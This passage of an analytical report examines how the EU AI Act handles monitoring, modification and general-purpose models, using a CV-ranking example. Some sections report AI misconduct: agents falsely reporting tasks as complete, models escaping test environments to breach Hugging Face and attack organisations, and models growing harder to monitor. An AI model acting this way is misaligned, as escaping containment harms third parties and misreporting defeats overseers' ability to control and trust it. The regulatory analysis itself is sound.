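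Most of the published audits had satisfactory ratios. The tools may be fair, but the researchers suspect that employers publish good results and withhold bad ones. A rejected applicant's lawyer could use a poor published ratio as evidence, so the company's own lawyers may consider it safer to publish nothing, and the employers with the worst tools have the strongest reason to disobey the law.

Enforcement might have changed that calculation, but the state's Comptroller called it "ineffective" in a December 2025 audit, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's notice, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), explains that the city agency had trouble detecting violations when employers disclosed nothing. State auditors reviewed 32 companies and found 17 potential violations where the city had found one, according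 to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the city has since promised improvements.

One in 17 is about 6 percent. If European authorities did no better, a CV-ranking firm that skipped a €2 million check and risked €10 million in fines and claims would face an expected penalty of about €600,000. The sample is small and the violations are only potential ones, so this is only an illustration.

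*New York Lawmakers Aim to Close Loopholes*, by Fisher Phillips, describes how an employer can escape the New York law by giving human managers the main part in the decision. The AI Act closes this gap. On the Commission's reading, a CV-ranking program remains high-risk even if a human reviews its output. The Act also places most duties on the provider, so an authority can deal with one software firm instead of hundreds of its customers. Because the provider doesn't have to publish its test results, it has less reason to fear testing its software honestly.

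The researchers in New York could at least read and compare the audits they found, but that secrecy will prevent outsiders from doing the same with the EU database. Since providers decide for themselves whether their programs belong in it, a missing entry will be as hard to interpret as a missing audit in New York.

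## Monitoring, modification and correction after release

Outsiders can't read the tests behind a declaration of conformity, so they will mostly learn of a fault once the system is in use. The AI Act requires the system to keep records, the provider to study them and report serious incidents, and the provider or an authority to correct a faulty system or take it off the market. For recruitment software, these duties begin in practice in December 2027, with the other high-risk rules.

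### From the log to the recall

Article 12 requires a high-risk system to log events automatically so that people can later trace dangerous situations and major changes to the system. Providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months. If a nurse learns after a year that her former classmates aren't getting interviews either, the hospitals may have already deleted the record of how the system ranked her.

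Under Article 72, the CV-ranking firm must collect and analyse data on its program's performance for as long as the program is in use. Much of the data has to come from employers, but they can't supply the most useful part, which is how well rejected applicants would have done the job. They only find out how well the people they hired do it, so a wrongful rejection looks the same in the log as a correct one. The firm could ask employers to interview a few low-ranked applicants chosen at random, but that would take up employers' time, and Article 72 doesn't expressly require it.

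Article 73 obliges the provider to report serious incidents to the authority of the country where they occurred. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) explains the deadlines, which run from the day the provider becomes aware of the incident:

| Incident | Report within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious incident that harms people's shared interests in several member states | 2 days |
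| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

A provider can meet a reporting deadline with an incomplete first report. It must then investigate, and it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could obscure the cause of the incident. A provider that updates its system every month would therefore benefit from keeping a copy of each version.

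Some providers have different reporting rules. Under the AI Act, makers of medical devices report only breaches of fundamental rights. Providers supervised by the AI Office report to the Office. The European Parliament and Council require the Office to pass the information to the authority in the provider's own country, but don't mention the authority in the country where the harm occurred.

If a provider has reason to think that its system breaks the rules, Article 20 obliges it to correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system immediately and to inform its customers, even if no incident has occurred. Deployers must tell both the provider and the authority about any serious incident they identify.

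If an authority has sufficient reason to think that a system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, it evaluates the system under Article 79. The authority can demand the documentation and, under stricter conditions, the source code. If the system breaks the rules, the authority orders the operator to fix, withdraw or recall it, normally within 15 working days. If the operator does not act, the authority can bar the system from the national market.

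### Compliant but dangerous

*Article 82*, in the European Commission's official online text, applies when an authority finds that a system "complies with this Regulation" but "nevertheless presents a risk" to health, safety, fundamental rights or other public interests. The authority first consults the national body responsible for fundamental rights. It must then require the operator to remove the risk, and the operator must correct every affected system it has supplied in the Union. The Commission later decides whether the authority's measure was justified.

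The legislators would not have needed the procedure in Article 82 if they had thought that every compliant system was safe. The 2008 framework contains a similar provision for ordinary products, so EU product law has long treated compliance and safety as separate findings.

A better objection is that Article 82 can never apply, because Article 9 already requires the remaining risk to be acceptable, so a dangerous system never complied. But Article 9 covers only known and reasonably foreseeable risks. A fault like the one with the nursing diploma may be neither, so a system could comply with Article 9 and still be dangerous.

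Article 82 doesn't oblige anyone to look for compliant systems that are dangerous. An authority needs a reason to open the evaluation, so somebody must already have noticed the harm. Since the provider broke no rule, it presumably pays no fine under the Act for what happened before the order.

### Changes that need a new assessment

The Act defines a substantial modification as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first conformity assessment, and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. The modified system counts as a new system and needs a new assessment. Recital 128 is broader and covers any change that "may affect" compliance, such as a change of operating system. An unplanned change with unmeasured effects therefore meets the recital's test but may not meet the definition.

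*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) applies the definition to the example of a retailer that buys a program a vendor has assessed for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The paper was written for the think tank CERRE, with support or input from members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft.

| Change | Substantial modification? |
|---|---|
| The retailer also uses it for promotions, adds staff attendance data and has it analyse videos of candidates | Likely, unless the first assessment covered this |
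| The retailer uses it for every job it advertises | Unclear |
| The retailer regularly retrains it on the last twelve months of applications | Unclear, since results may shift between groups |
| The retailer changes the scoring weights and cut-off in the vendor's settings | Unclear, since the risk may change though the code does not |
| The vendor replaces the underlying model | Depends on what the first assessment anticipated |

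If the retailer makes a substantial modification, it becomes the provider and takes on all the provider's duties. Under the Omnibus, the original vendor must give it documentation, access for testing, and information about known limitations and failure modes. This duty applies to recruitment software from December 2027. Article 96 of the Act requires the European Commission to issue guidelines on substantial modification, which the AI Office was still preparing in June 2026.

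Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn after release don't count as substantial if the provider determined them at the first assessment and described them in the technical file. *Update Opacity* (2026) describes a plan for these changes as an envelope, which sets out the updates the provider will allow and how far it expects performance to shift. *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (2026) proposes a strict version for credit decisions. An AI agent may improve only its harness, the software around the model, by choosing from a fixed set of edits under a fixed rule for accepting them. Before anyone uses the system, the provider can therefore describe every version the agent could reach.

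The exception makes sense because a firm that had to repeat the assessment for every small repair would make fewer repairs, and applicants would live with known faults for longer. But Schnurr points out that providers can choose strategically how broadly to define the first assessment. If a provider wrote "we will replace the model when a better one appears", almost any later change would count as foreseen, and an assessor would have nothing to test.

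### Is it still the same system?

The rules on modification depend on someone being able to tell whether an updated system is still the one that passed conformity assessment. Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, treats this as a philosophical problem about artefacts. He imagines a hospital program that sorts emergency patients into high and low priority. During an outbreak of respiratory disease, the provider retrains it every night for about a month, adds limits on unequal treatment by age, and changes how it explains its decisions. The hospital's engineers also make their own changes. Accuracy stays stable and the provider insists the system is the same, but many clinicians no longer recognise it.

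On Ferrario's account, a system remains the same if three things stay the same:

- its function, here sorting patients by priority;
- its trustworthiness profile, meaning the commitments by which people judge whether it works properly, such as accuracy, fairness and useful explanations;
- its trustworthiness level, meaning how well it meets those commitments.

The hospital program still has the same function, but the new fairness limits and explanations change its profile. Unless the provider planned those changes, it seems right to treat the result as a different program from the one that passed the conformity assessment, however accurate it is.

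The trustworthiness level is harder to apply. On a strict reading, any measurable change in it would end the system's existence. Ferrario therefore suggests combining the measures into one indicator with a few broad steps, and considering a new assessment when the system drops a step. This prevents false alarms, but a gain in accuracy can then hide a loss in fairness. Separate limits for each group would be safer, even if they cause more reassessments.

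Small updates can also add up to a large change. If each monthly update lowers the shortlisting rate of older applicants by half a percentage point, the rate falls by six points in a year, though nobody would call any single update substantial. The firm therefore has to compare each version with the one it assessed, not with last month's. The legal definition of substantial modification supports this, since it refers to the initial assessment.

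Ferrario also finds that the Act has no test for whether two standalone systems, such as CV rankers, are the same system when both are in use at the same time. If a reseller offers the CV-ranking program under another name with a different interface, it isn't clear whether an order to correct one version extends to the other. He considers it unworkable in practice to anticipate every permissible change, so better planning won't eliminate the problem.

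### Replacing the CV ranker's model

Suppose the CV-ranking firm built its program on another company's language model, and that company withdraws the model. The model both reads and scores the CVs, as in the tools that *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* examines, so replacing it can change what information the program takes from a CV as well as how it scores that information.

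In this example, which uses invented figures, the firm tests the old and new models on the same CVs and scales the results to a million applications a year.

| Wrongful rejections a year | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants under 55 (950,000 applications) | 950 | 190 |
| Applicants aged 55 and over (50,000 applications) | 50 | 500 |
| Total | 1,000 | 690 |
| Total if recruiters catch 80 percent | 200 | 138 |

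The new model makes 31 percent fewer mistakes, and the total stays well below the firm's own limit of 500. But an older applicant is now ten times as likely to suffer one. An assessor could reasonably conclude that the change affects compliance with the requirements on bias and risk management.

Whether the firm needs a new assessment depends on its technical file. If the file doesn't mention replacing the model, the change is unplanned and the firm needs a new assessment. If the file mentions only "model updates" in general, the firm can argue that it foresaw the change, but the argument is weak because nobody assessed the effects. If the file allows a replacement only when no age group's error rate more than doubles, the new model fails that test, and the firm must repair it or start a new assessment. The exception for learning systems probably doesn't help, because installing a different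 model isn't learning, so the firm has to rely on the words "foreseen or planned" in the general definition.

The firm makes this decision itself, and a new assessment would be another round of internal control. An authority checking the decision later would have to compare the two versions, which may be impossible once the supplier has switched off the old model. The firm can reduce this problem by saving the old model's answers to a fixed set of CVs. The firm also needs warning of the change. Article 25(4) requires a written agreement with the supplier on the information and technical access the firm needs, and the Omnibus made breaches of this duty punishable by fines.

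### Chained systems and agents

A system can also start to fail without being changed itself. Schnurr describes a hospital where one program estimates a patient's surgical risk and another uses that estimate to set its threshold for raising an alarm after the operation. The first program's provider recalibrates it on newer patients, under a plan declared in advance. This improves the estimates for elderly people, but it also gives the second program inputs outside the range its provider tested, so its alarms may become less reliable. Neither program has undergone a substantial modification, but the combination may be more dangerous.

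AI agents take this further, because they plan a series of steps, call on other software and act on the results with little human involvement. A recruitment agent might screen CVs, book interviews and write the rejection emails. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Leon Smith and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways an agent can change in use. If it chooses from a documented list of tools, and the provider tested this, its behaviour is part of the assessed design. If it updates its own model from data it receives in use, and the provider didn't plan for this, the change may be a substantial modification. The hardest case is drift, in which the agent gradually accumulates memories or combines its tools in ways nobody expected.

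Assessors can't test every sequence of tools in advance. With k tools and n steps, an agent can follow up to kⁿ paths, so 20 tools and six steps allow 64 million. Some agents also find new tools while they work. Article 25(4) relies on the provider having a contract with each supplier, which is impossible for a tool that nobody knew the agent would use. The assessment may then no longer match the tools the agent uses.

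Nannini and colleagues propose that the provider of an AI agent should, at minimum, save the agent's tools, memory and permissions at regular intervals, compare its behaviour with the assessed baseline, and set automatic alarms for drift. The provider would also need a written procedure for deciding when drift amounts to a substantial modification. The agent's own account of its work isn't enough for monitoring, because researchers have found agents reporting tasks as complete when the state of the system showed they weren't.

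They conclude that providers can't lawfully place high-risk agents with untraceable drift on the EU market. They wrote in April 2026, before the Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules, so their conclusion would apply to recruitment agents from December 2027. It is persuasive for an agent whose drift is untraceable, because a provider that can't detect a change can't show that its system still complies. It is less persuasive for an agent with a fixed list of tools and a memory that the provider clears after each vacancy, though that agent would also be less useful.

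General-purpose assistants may fall entirely outside the procedure. An office assistant clearing a manager's inbox might sort job applications by merit, although nobody deployed it for recruitment. Schnurr notes that the Act's rule on changed purposes doesn't suit a purpose that emerges from the system's own behaviour. Such an assistant also has no initial assessment to compare it with.

### Harms that raise no alarm

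The fault with the nursing diploma would probably never produce an incident report. If it affects 400 applications a year across 100 hospitals, each hospital sees about four, and nobody there has a reason to connect them. Even if the firm found the pattern, it might have no duty to report it. Under the European Commission's draft, a breach of fundamental rights is reportable only if it interferes with those rights significantly and on a large scale. Having attended a college that has since closed isn't a protected characteristic, although the fault might amount to indirect age discrimination if most of the college's graduates are older.

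The Commission wants this filter so that authorities don't receive reports that need no action. That is reasonable, since a small authority could easily miss an important case among thousands of trivial ones. But people can often recognize a large-scale harm only by adding up many small cases, and a system for reporting large-scale harms doesn't collect those.

Discrimination can be invisible to each person it affects. Suppose the program shortlists 10 percent of equally qualified men and 8 percent of equally qualified women. A rejected woman can't tell from her own result that the program favors men, because most men are rejected too. By the usual statistical standards, an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference requires about 3,200 qualified applicants of each sex. An employer with 200 qualified applicants a year would need 32 years to reach that number. The provider sees far more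 applications and could reach it within weeks or even days, so it should be the one to monitor for discrimination, provided it knows the applicants' sex and receives the results.

Checking for ethnic bias requires more sensitive data. The Omnibus lets deployers as well as providers process such data to detect bias, under strict conditions, but it doesn't require deployers to check for it. An applicant may ask for an explanation of a decision, but she won't learn from an answer such as "too little experience" that the program scores men with the same experience higher.

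An equality body is better placed to find out, but only once somebody suspects the program. It can obtain the provider's documentation through the market surveillance authority. If the documents aren't enough, it can ask that authority to organise tests, such as submitting pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's name.

Causation can be hard to show even after someone has found the fault. Under the Commission's draft, the test is whether the harm would probably have occurred without the incident, and indirect causes count, such as a wrong scan analysis that leads a doctor to the wrong treatment. Suppose a fault keeps 100 qualified people off shortlists, and each would otherwise have had a 20 percent chance of getting the job. About 20 of them lost a job because of the fault, but none can show that she was probably one of the 20. In discrimination cases, the draft avoids this problem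 by treating the exclusion itself as the harm, but the problem remains for other faults.

A provider may also have little reason to look closely. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, model a vendor that decides how much to spend on preventing harm, and a customer that decides how closely to monitor the product. In simplified form:

Expected penalty = size of penalty × probability of harm × exposure to detection

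If switching to another vendor is expensive, the customer gains little from finding a fault, so it monitors less. The vendor's exposure then falls, and it spends less on prevention while still meeting every visible requirement. In one worked example, the probability of harm is 60 percent if the vendor does nothing. A vendor with locked-in customers reduces this to 37 percent, and one whose customers can switch more easily reduces it to 27 percent. Adding independent audits reduces it to zero. The example gives the audits as much weight as certain detection, but less than half that weight would have produced the same result.

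The model uses illustrative numbers and isn't evidence about actual firms, but its mechanism is plausible for recruitment software, which employers build into their other systems. Burnat and Davidson recommend incident reports as a source of evidence that the vendor doesn't control, but under the Act the provider writes the main report. The employer, as deployer, has a separate duty to inform the authority. That information is more independent, but it depends on the employer noticing the problem.

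### What the 2026 amendments relaxed

The original Act required the Commission to adopt a binding template for monitoring plans by February 2026. The European Parliament and Council have replaced that template with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027, three months before the rules for recruitment software apply. Providers must still monitor their systems, but the Parliament and Council argue that a binding template wasn't strictly necessary and that providers should be able to design monitoring that fits their organisation.

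There is a good case for not fixing a single monitoring template in 2026. A hospital can often find out within days whether a triage program was wrong, while an employer may never find out that it wrongly rejected an applicant, so one form would suit neither well. Because nobody has yet monitored a system under the Act, the template would have been based on guesses. Providers might also have assumed that filling it in was all they had to do.

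Authorities will find it harder to compare providers that design their own monitoring. One hiring firm may report error rates by age and sex while its competitor reports only the number of complaints. Ferrario recommends standard reporting for this reason, and points to the structured templates for following up medical devices. A few compulsory items, such as error rates for named groups and a list of changes since the assessment, would have left providers free to design the rest.

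The exemption for older systems of unchanged design is a larger gap, because Article 111(2) doesn't limit it to the first assessment. Recital 39 allows further units of the same type and model to go on sale without additional obligations, so on a literal reading the duties to monitor and report incidents don't apply either, though other laws, including those against discrimination, still apply.

The case for the exemption is that firms designed these products before the standards existed, and that requiring all of them to comply on the same day would overwhelm providers and authorities. Product law commonly exempts goods already on sale for similar reasons. But the exemption also gives firms a reason not to change their designs. If correcting the program's treatment of older applicants required a significant redesign, the firm would lose its exemption.

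The Act also has no test for whether standalone software is still the same "type and model", so a firm could call next year's version the same model to keep the exemption. Many of these exemptions may not last long, because a program that depends on another company's language model can keep its design unchanged only until that company withdraws the model.

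## General-purpose models and systemic risk

The company that supplies the CV-ranking firm's language model has its own duties under the Act. Its customers also use the model to write code, summarise contracts and plan holidays, and the company may never have thought about recruitment. The risk tiers depend on an intended purpose, so they can't classify a model with so many uses. According to the European Parliament's research service, the Act instead regulates general-purpose models by their capabilities, while it regulates AI systems by their risks. Legislators could otherwise have put all general-purpose models in the high-risk tier, since somebody might use one to rank applicants, or left them unregulated, since their developers name no dangerous use.

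The legal definition of a general-purpose model, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 51*, covers models that display "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different products. The model itself does not undergo a conformity assessment or bear a CE mark. The CV-ranking firm has to assess its own program with the model inside it, but the model's supplier makes no declaration of conformity and needs no approval before release.

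### Duties for every model, and extra duties for some

Article 53 applies to every provider of a general-purpose model. The provider must:

- keep technical documentation and give it to the AI Office on request;
- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations;
- adopt a policy for complying with copyright law;
- publish a summary of the content it used for training.

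According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), these duties apply from 2 August 2025. Providers of models on the market before then have until August 2027 to comply. Free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless they pose systemic risk. None of the four duties sets a standard for how safely a model must behave.

Article 55 contains the safety duties, which apply only to models with systemic risk. The online edition of *Article 55* quotes the definition, which limits systemic risk to risks "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. These risks must be able to spread at scale across the value chain and have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. Providers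 must evaluate these models, including through adversarial testing, and must assess and reduce systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack.

### The compute threshold

Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 111* describes high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. According to the recital, people may understand a model's capabilities better after its release. A provider knows beforehand how much computation it will use to train the model, so the Act uses that amount as a proxy. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, the official text, the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps.

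For language models, engineers usually estimate the total like this:

Training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters the model uses for each piece of text, and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, it is trained on. A model with 120 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens takes about 1.08 × 10^25 operations to train, just over the threshold.

The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the threshold or of learning that it will. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* explains that training takes considerable planning, so providers can often know this before training ends. A provider may then contest the presumption, but Technology's Legal Edge (2025) reports that, under the Commission's guidelines, it has to argue from what the model can do. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13* lists the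 criteria, which include the size of the model and its training data, and the European Commission also mentions capability tests, the number of users and access to tools. The threshold therefore mainly determines whether the provider must show that the model is not among the most capable or the Commission must show that it is.

### What the Code of Practice asks of providers

Article 55 doesn't specify which tests to run or how much risk is acceptable. A Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, supplies much of the detail. Signing it is voluntary, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have signed. Its safety and security chapter sets out roughly this procedure:

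1. The provider writes a framework for managing systemic risk, which includes points during training at which it will run lighter tests.
2. It identifies the risks. It must always consider four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It must also look for others, such as threats to fundamental rights.
3. It analyses each risk using research, past incidents, expert opinion and tests of the model. Some of the tests must be open-ended, to look for behaviour that nobody expected.
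4. It compares the results with acceptance criteria from its framework, and leaves a safety margin.
5. If a risk is unacceptable, it adds safeguards, restricts the model, or doesn't release it.
6. It sends the AI Office a report on the model, normally by the day of release, and reports serious incidents afterwards. For a serious cybersecurity breach, it has five days.

The Code also requires the provider to assign responsibility for all this. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) distinguishes four roles: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring those who own it, and providing assurance. People in these roles need enough staff, money, information and computing power. This is sensible, but like EN 18286 it concerns the organisation, so a company can fill all four roles and still misjudge its model.

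The open-ended tests in the third step address unforeseen harm more directly than anything in Article 9, but they still depend on someone recognising a strange result as dangerous.

Testing for dangerous capabilities also differs from testing the CV-ranking program for errors. The firm wants to know how often its program fails in ordinary use, whereas the model's developer wants to know the most its model could do to help a determined attacker. A successful attempt proves that the model has a capability, but a failed one may only show that the testers didn't try hard enough. Suppose a model has a 10 percent chance of completing each of several difficult tasks on any one attempt. A tester who allows one attempt per task will report a success rate of about 10 percent, while one who allows ten independent attempts will report about 65 percent (1 − 0.9^10) for the same model and tasks.

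The fourth step leaves the most to the provider. A company might decide, for example, that its model is acceptable if it completes fewer than half of a set of simulated cyberattacks, and add safeguards at 40 percent to leave a margin. Such a limit is useful when nobody can estimate the probability of an attack, because the company can measure the model's score before any harm occurs. But somebody still has to judge how dangerous a model is at 40 percent, and a competitor could choose 60 percent instead.

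Independent evaluators provide some check. Under the Code, a provider normally has to use them unless its model is similar to one that has already proved safe enough or it can't find anyone qualified. The second exception could matter a good deal because there are few qualified evaluators. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on a workshop the AI Office held about what qualifications and independence to require.

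### How this differs from conformity assessment

| | High-risk AI system | Model with systemic risk, under the Code |
|---|---|---|
| Who judges it before release | The provider or a notified body, depending on the system | The provider, normally with independent evaluators |
| When | Before release, and again after a substantial modification | During training, before release and throughout the model's life |
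| Against what | Articles 8 to 15 and 17, for a stated purpose | The provider's own acceptance criteria for each systemic risk |
| What the provider produces | A technical file, a declaration of conformity and a CE mark | A framework and a model report for the AI Office |
| What following the rulebook earns | A presumption of conformity, if the rulebook is a harmonised standard | A recognised way to demonstrate compliance, with no presumption |

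Whether following a code of practice creates a presumption of conformity affects who wins a close case. The European Parliament and Council confirmed in recital 41 of the Omnibus that the codes have "limited legal effect" and don't grant that presumption. For that reason, they removed the Commission's power to approve a code by a formal legal act. The Commission now publishes its assessment of whether the Code is adequate, and providers may rely on a code that passes. A signatory can therefore point to the Code as evidence that it complied, but the AI Office doesn't have to presume that it did.

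Under Article 55, a provider that follows neither an approved code nor a harmonised standard must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance". No harmonised standard exists for general-purpose models, and the European Parliament's research service found that the Commission had not requested one by October 2026. Providers of these models therefore cannot yet obtain the legal protection that EN 18286 gives companies with high-risk systems.

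The model's developer gets less from compliance than the CV-ranking firm does, but it discloses more. The firm shares its file only if an authority asks for it, while a signatory sends its framework and model report to the AI Office without being asked. An official can then see that two companies have set their limits at 40 and 60 percent, and ask why.

### What the AI Office can do

The AI Office has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026, as EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) reports. Articles 88 to 93 give the Commission exclusive power over general-purpose models, and it has entrusted the work to the Office. The powers build on one another:

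- Under Article 91, the Commission can demand documents and information.
- Under Article 92, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and can require access to the model, including its source code. It may do this if the documents are insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk.
- Under Article 93, it can require the provider to comply, to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

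A panel of 60 independent scientists can send the AI Office a formal alert about a model that may pose a systemic risk. Companies that build on a model can complain about its provider, and the Office has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers.

Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026). The €15 million maximum applies to companies with a turnover below €500 million. The 7 percent figure in a Reuters report in Dunya News, *EU tech chief Virkkunen says AI rules can tackle rogue systems* (2026), is the maximum for prohibited practices. When the Commission sets a fine, it must take into account any commitments the provider has made under a code of practice.

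The Office can do more here than a notified body because it doesn't need the provider to apply to it or pay it, and it can test a model at any time after release. It is unclear whether it has enough staff. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, reports criticism in Europe of the pace and resourcing of enforcement, and recital 29 of the Omnibus calls on the Commission to give the Office enough permanent employees with technical expertise.

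### The agents that left their test environments

The Office's first major case concerns two incidents from the summer of 2026. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had left a test environment and breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic said that its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises both disclosures.

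In late August, the Commission asked more than 30 AI companies about their safety and security measures. OpenAI and Anthropic also handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and later sent formal requests (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The Office asked about every instance in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had since changed (European Commission, *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*). It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

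Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission could open formal proceedings that month or in January. Stanciuc quotes a spokesperson as saying the Commission was still assessing the replies. So far the Commission has only requested information, and it hasn't found that either company broke the law.

It may not have the power to, because the Act excludes research, testing and development of models before they reach the market. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that Article 2(8) puts such activities outside the Act's scope, and Article 3(63) leaves models in that phase out of the definition of a general-purpose model. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing, and that legislators never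 envisaged agents escaping from tests.

A Commission official agreed, speaking anonymously to Euronews, that the Commission would not enforce the Act in the testing phase. But the official said the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and then affects the EU market. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

The comparison is a good reason to have such a rule, but the exclusion as written doesn't depend on whether anyone outside was harmed. Article 2(8) withdraws the exclusion for testing in real-world conditions, but the Act defines that as testing a system for its intended purpose, and an escape hardly fits that definition.

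The Commission has better arguments elsewhere in the Act. Article 55, which *EU AI Act* reproduces, requires providers to assess systemic risks that may stem from "the development" of a model as well as from its release and use. Recital 97 exempts some models that companies use only internally, but not those with systemic risk. Both companies also have models on the market, so both have providers' duties under Article 55. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

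That seems the stronger route, although it may depend on which models escaped. The company's existing duties plausibly covered a model's development if it was a new version of one already on sale, but Scannell's reading fits the wording better if the model was entirely new.

If he is right, the Act leaves a gap that a stricter assessment before release could not close, because the harm came before release. Under the Code, signatories commit to running tests during training, but the AI Office would then have little power to enforce that commitment for a model its developer hasn't put on the market.

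Loss of control and cyberattacks were both on the Code's list a year before the incidents, so these harms were foreseen. But there is no good estimate of how likely they are, and incident records may not provide one soon. Members of the scientific panel are concerned that many incidents may go unreported, according to Euronews.

### How risk passes down the supply chain

Suppose forty companies sell hiring software, and each program has a 1 percent chance of a serious fault that shuts out a particular group of applicants. On average, 0.4 of the forty programs will have such a fault. If the companies trained separate models and the faults are independent, an applicant whom one program shuts out can nearly always find an employer that uses a program without the fault. If all forty programs use the same model and any fault would come from that model, the average is still 0.4, but there is a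 1 percent chance that every program will shut her out.

This is a risk that spreads across the value chain, as the definition of systemic risk requires. It probably still falls outside Article 55 if the fault is something as mundane as undervaluing a nursing diploma, because that has nothing to do with high-impact capabilities. Protection then depends on what each company in the chain tells the next:

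| Who must inform whom | What the law requires | Main exception |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer to any company building on the model (Article 53) | Information on capabilities and limitations | Open-source models without systemic risk |
| Model developer to the provider of a high-risk system (Article 25(4)) | Information, technical access and other help, by written agreement | None for general-purpose models |
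| Original vendor to a company that turns its system into a high-risk one (Article 25(2)) | Documentation, access for testing, and known limitations and failure modes | The vendor has ruled out high-risk use |

The exception in the last row was in the original Act, and the Omnibus kept it when it specified what the vendor must hand over. The original vendor doesn't have to hand over anything if it "has clearly specified" that nobody is to change its system into a high-risk one. There is a fair reason for this, since a small company that sells a meeting assistant shouldn't have to support a bank that turns the assistant into a CV ranker against its instructions. But a single sentence in the terms of sale may be enough, and every vendor has a reason to include it. A bank that makes the change anyway becomes the provider and has to assess the system without being told about its known faults.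 In principle the bank should then fail its own assessment, but it might not notice that information was missing.

Article 25(4) has no such opt-out, and its exemption for free and open-source components doesn't extend to general-purpose models. The CV-ranking firm therefore needs a written agreement with the model's developer even if anyone can download the model. A developer with thousands of such users seems unlikely to sign an agreement with each.

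The firm could also retrain the model for its own purposes. Under the European Commission's guidelines, it would become the provider of a new model only if the retraining took more than about a third of the original training compute. Few hiring firms will come near that figure, so the original developer usually keeps its duties for the model, and the firm is responsible only for its program. The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

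All this information concerns faults that somebody has already found. A developer that has never tested its model on nursing diplomas can truthfully report no known problem with them. Article 25 also doesn't oblige any of the forty firms that discovers the fault to tell the developer, who could warn the others.

### Is compute a sound proxy for uncertain harm?

The best reason to use a compute threshold is that it can help with harms nobody has anticipated. Annex III covers only the uses that legislators thought of, and Article 9 covers only the risks that a provider can reasonably foresee. A compute threshold brings a model under supervision because the model is likely to be unusually capable, whatever those capabilities turn out to be. The amount of compute is also known before release and doesn't depend on how the provider describes its product.

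The weakness is that compute measures an ingredient of a model and not what the model can do, much less what people will do with it. Three hypothetical models show where it goes wrong:

| Model | Training compute | Result |
|---|---|---|
| An inefficient general model that has fallen behind its rivals | 3 × 10^25 | Presumed to pose systemic risk unless the provider rebuts this |
| A general model that newer methods have made just as capable as the leaders | 4 × 10^24 | Not presumed to, so the Commission must notice it |
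| A model that only designs proteins | 10^24 | Probably not a general-purpose model, so outside these rules |

Better training methods will make the second case more common. If they halve the compute needed for a given capability each year, a capability that took 10^25 operations in 2024 takes 2.5 × 10^24 in 2026. Cheaper hardware, by contrast, brings mediocre models above the threshold. The Commission must update the threshold when necessary, but it was still 10^25 when the Omnibus took effect in July 2026. A provider can also deliberately keep its training compute just below the threshold. The developer of the 120-billion-parameter model could do this by cutting its training data by 8 percent, which would hardly change what the model can do.

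Training compute also doesn't reflect what happens to a model after training. A model that is fairly harmless when it only answers questions can be much more dangerous when it can run programs and use the internet. The Commission can consider access to tools when it designates a model, but tool access does not affect the presumption.

Training compute is a reasonably good trigger for closer examination but a poor estimate of risk. The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. A model trained with more compute may be able to do more damage, but compute is at most a partial measure of severity and doesn't measure probability. The threshold's errors are tolerable as long as somebody examines the models above it and keeps looking for dangerous ones below it. A company can contest the classification if its model is wrongly caught, but the public depends on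 the AI Office to identify capable models that fall below the threshold.

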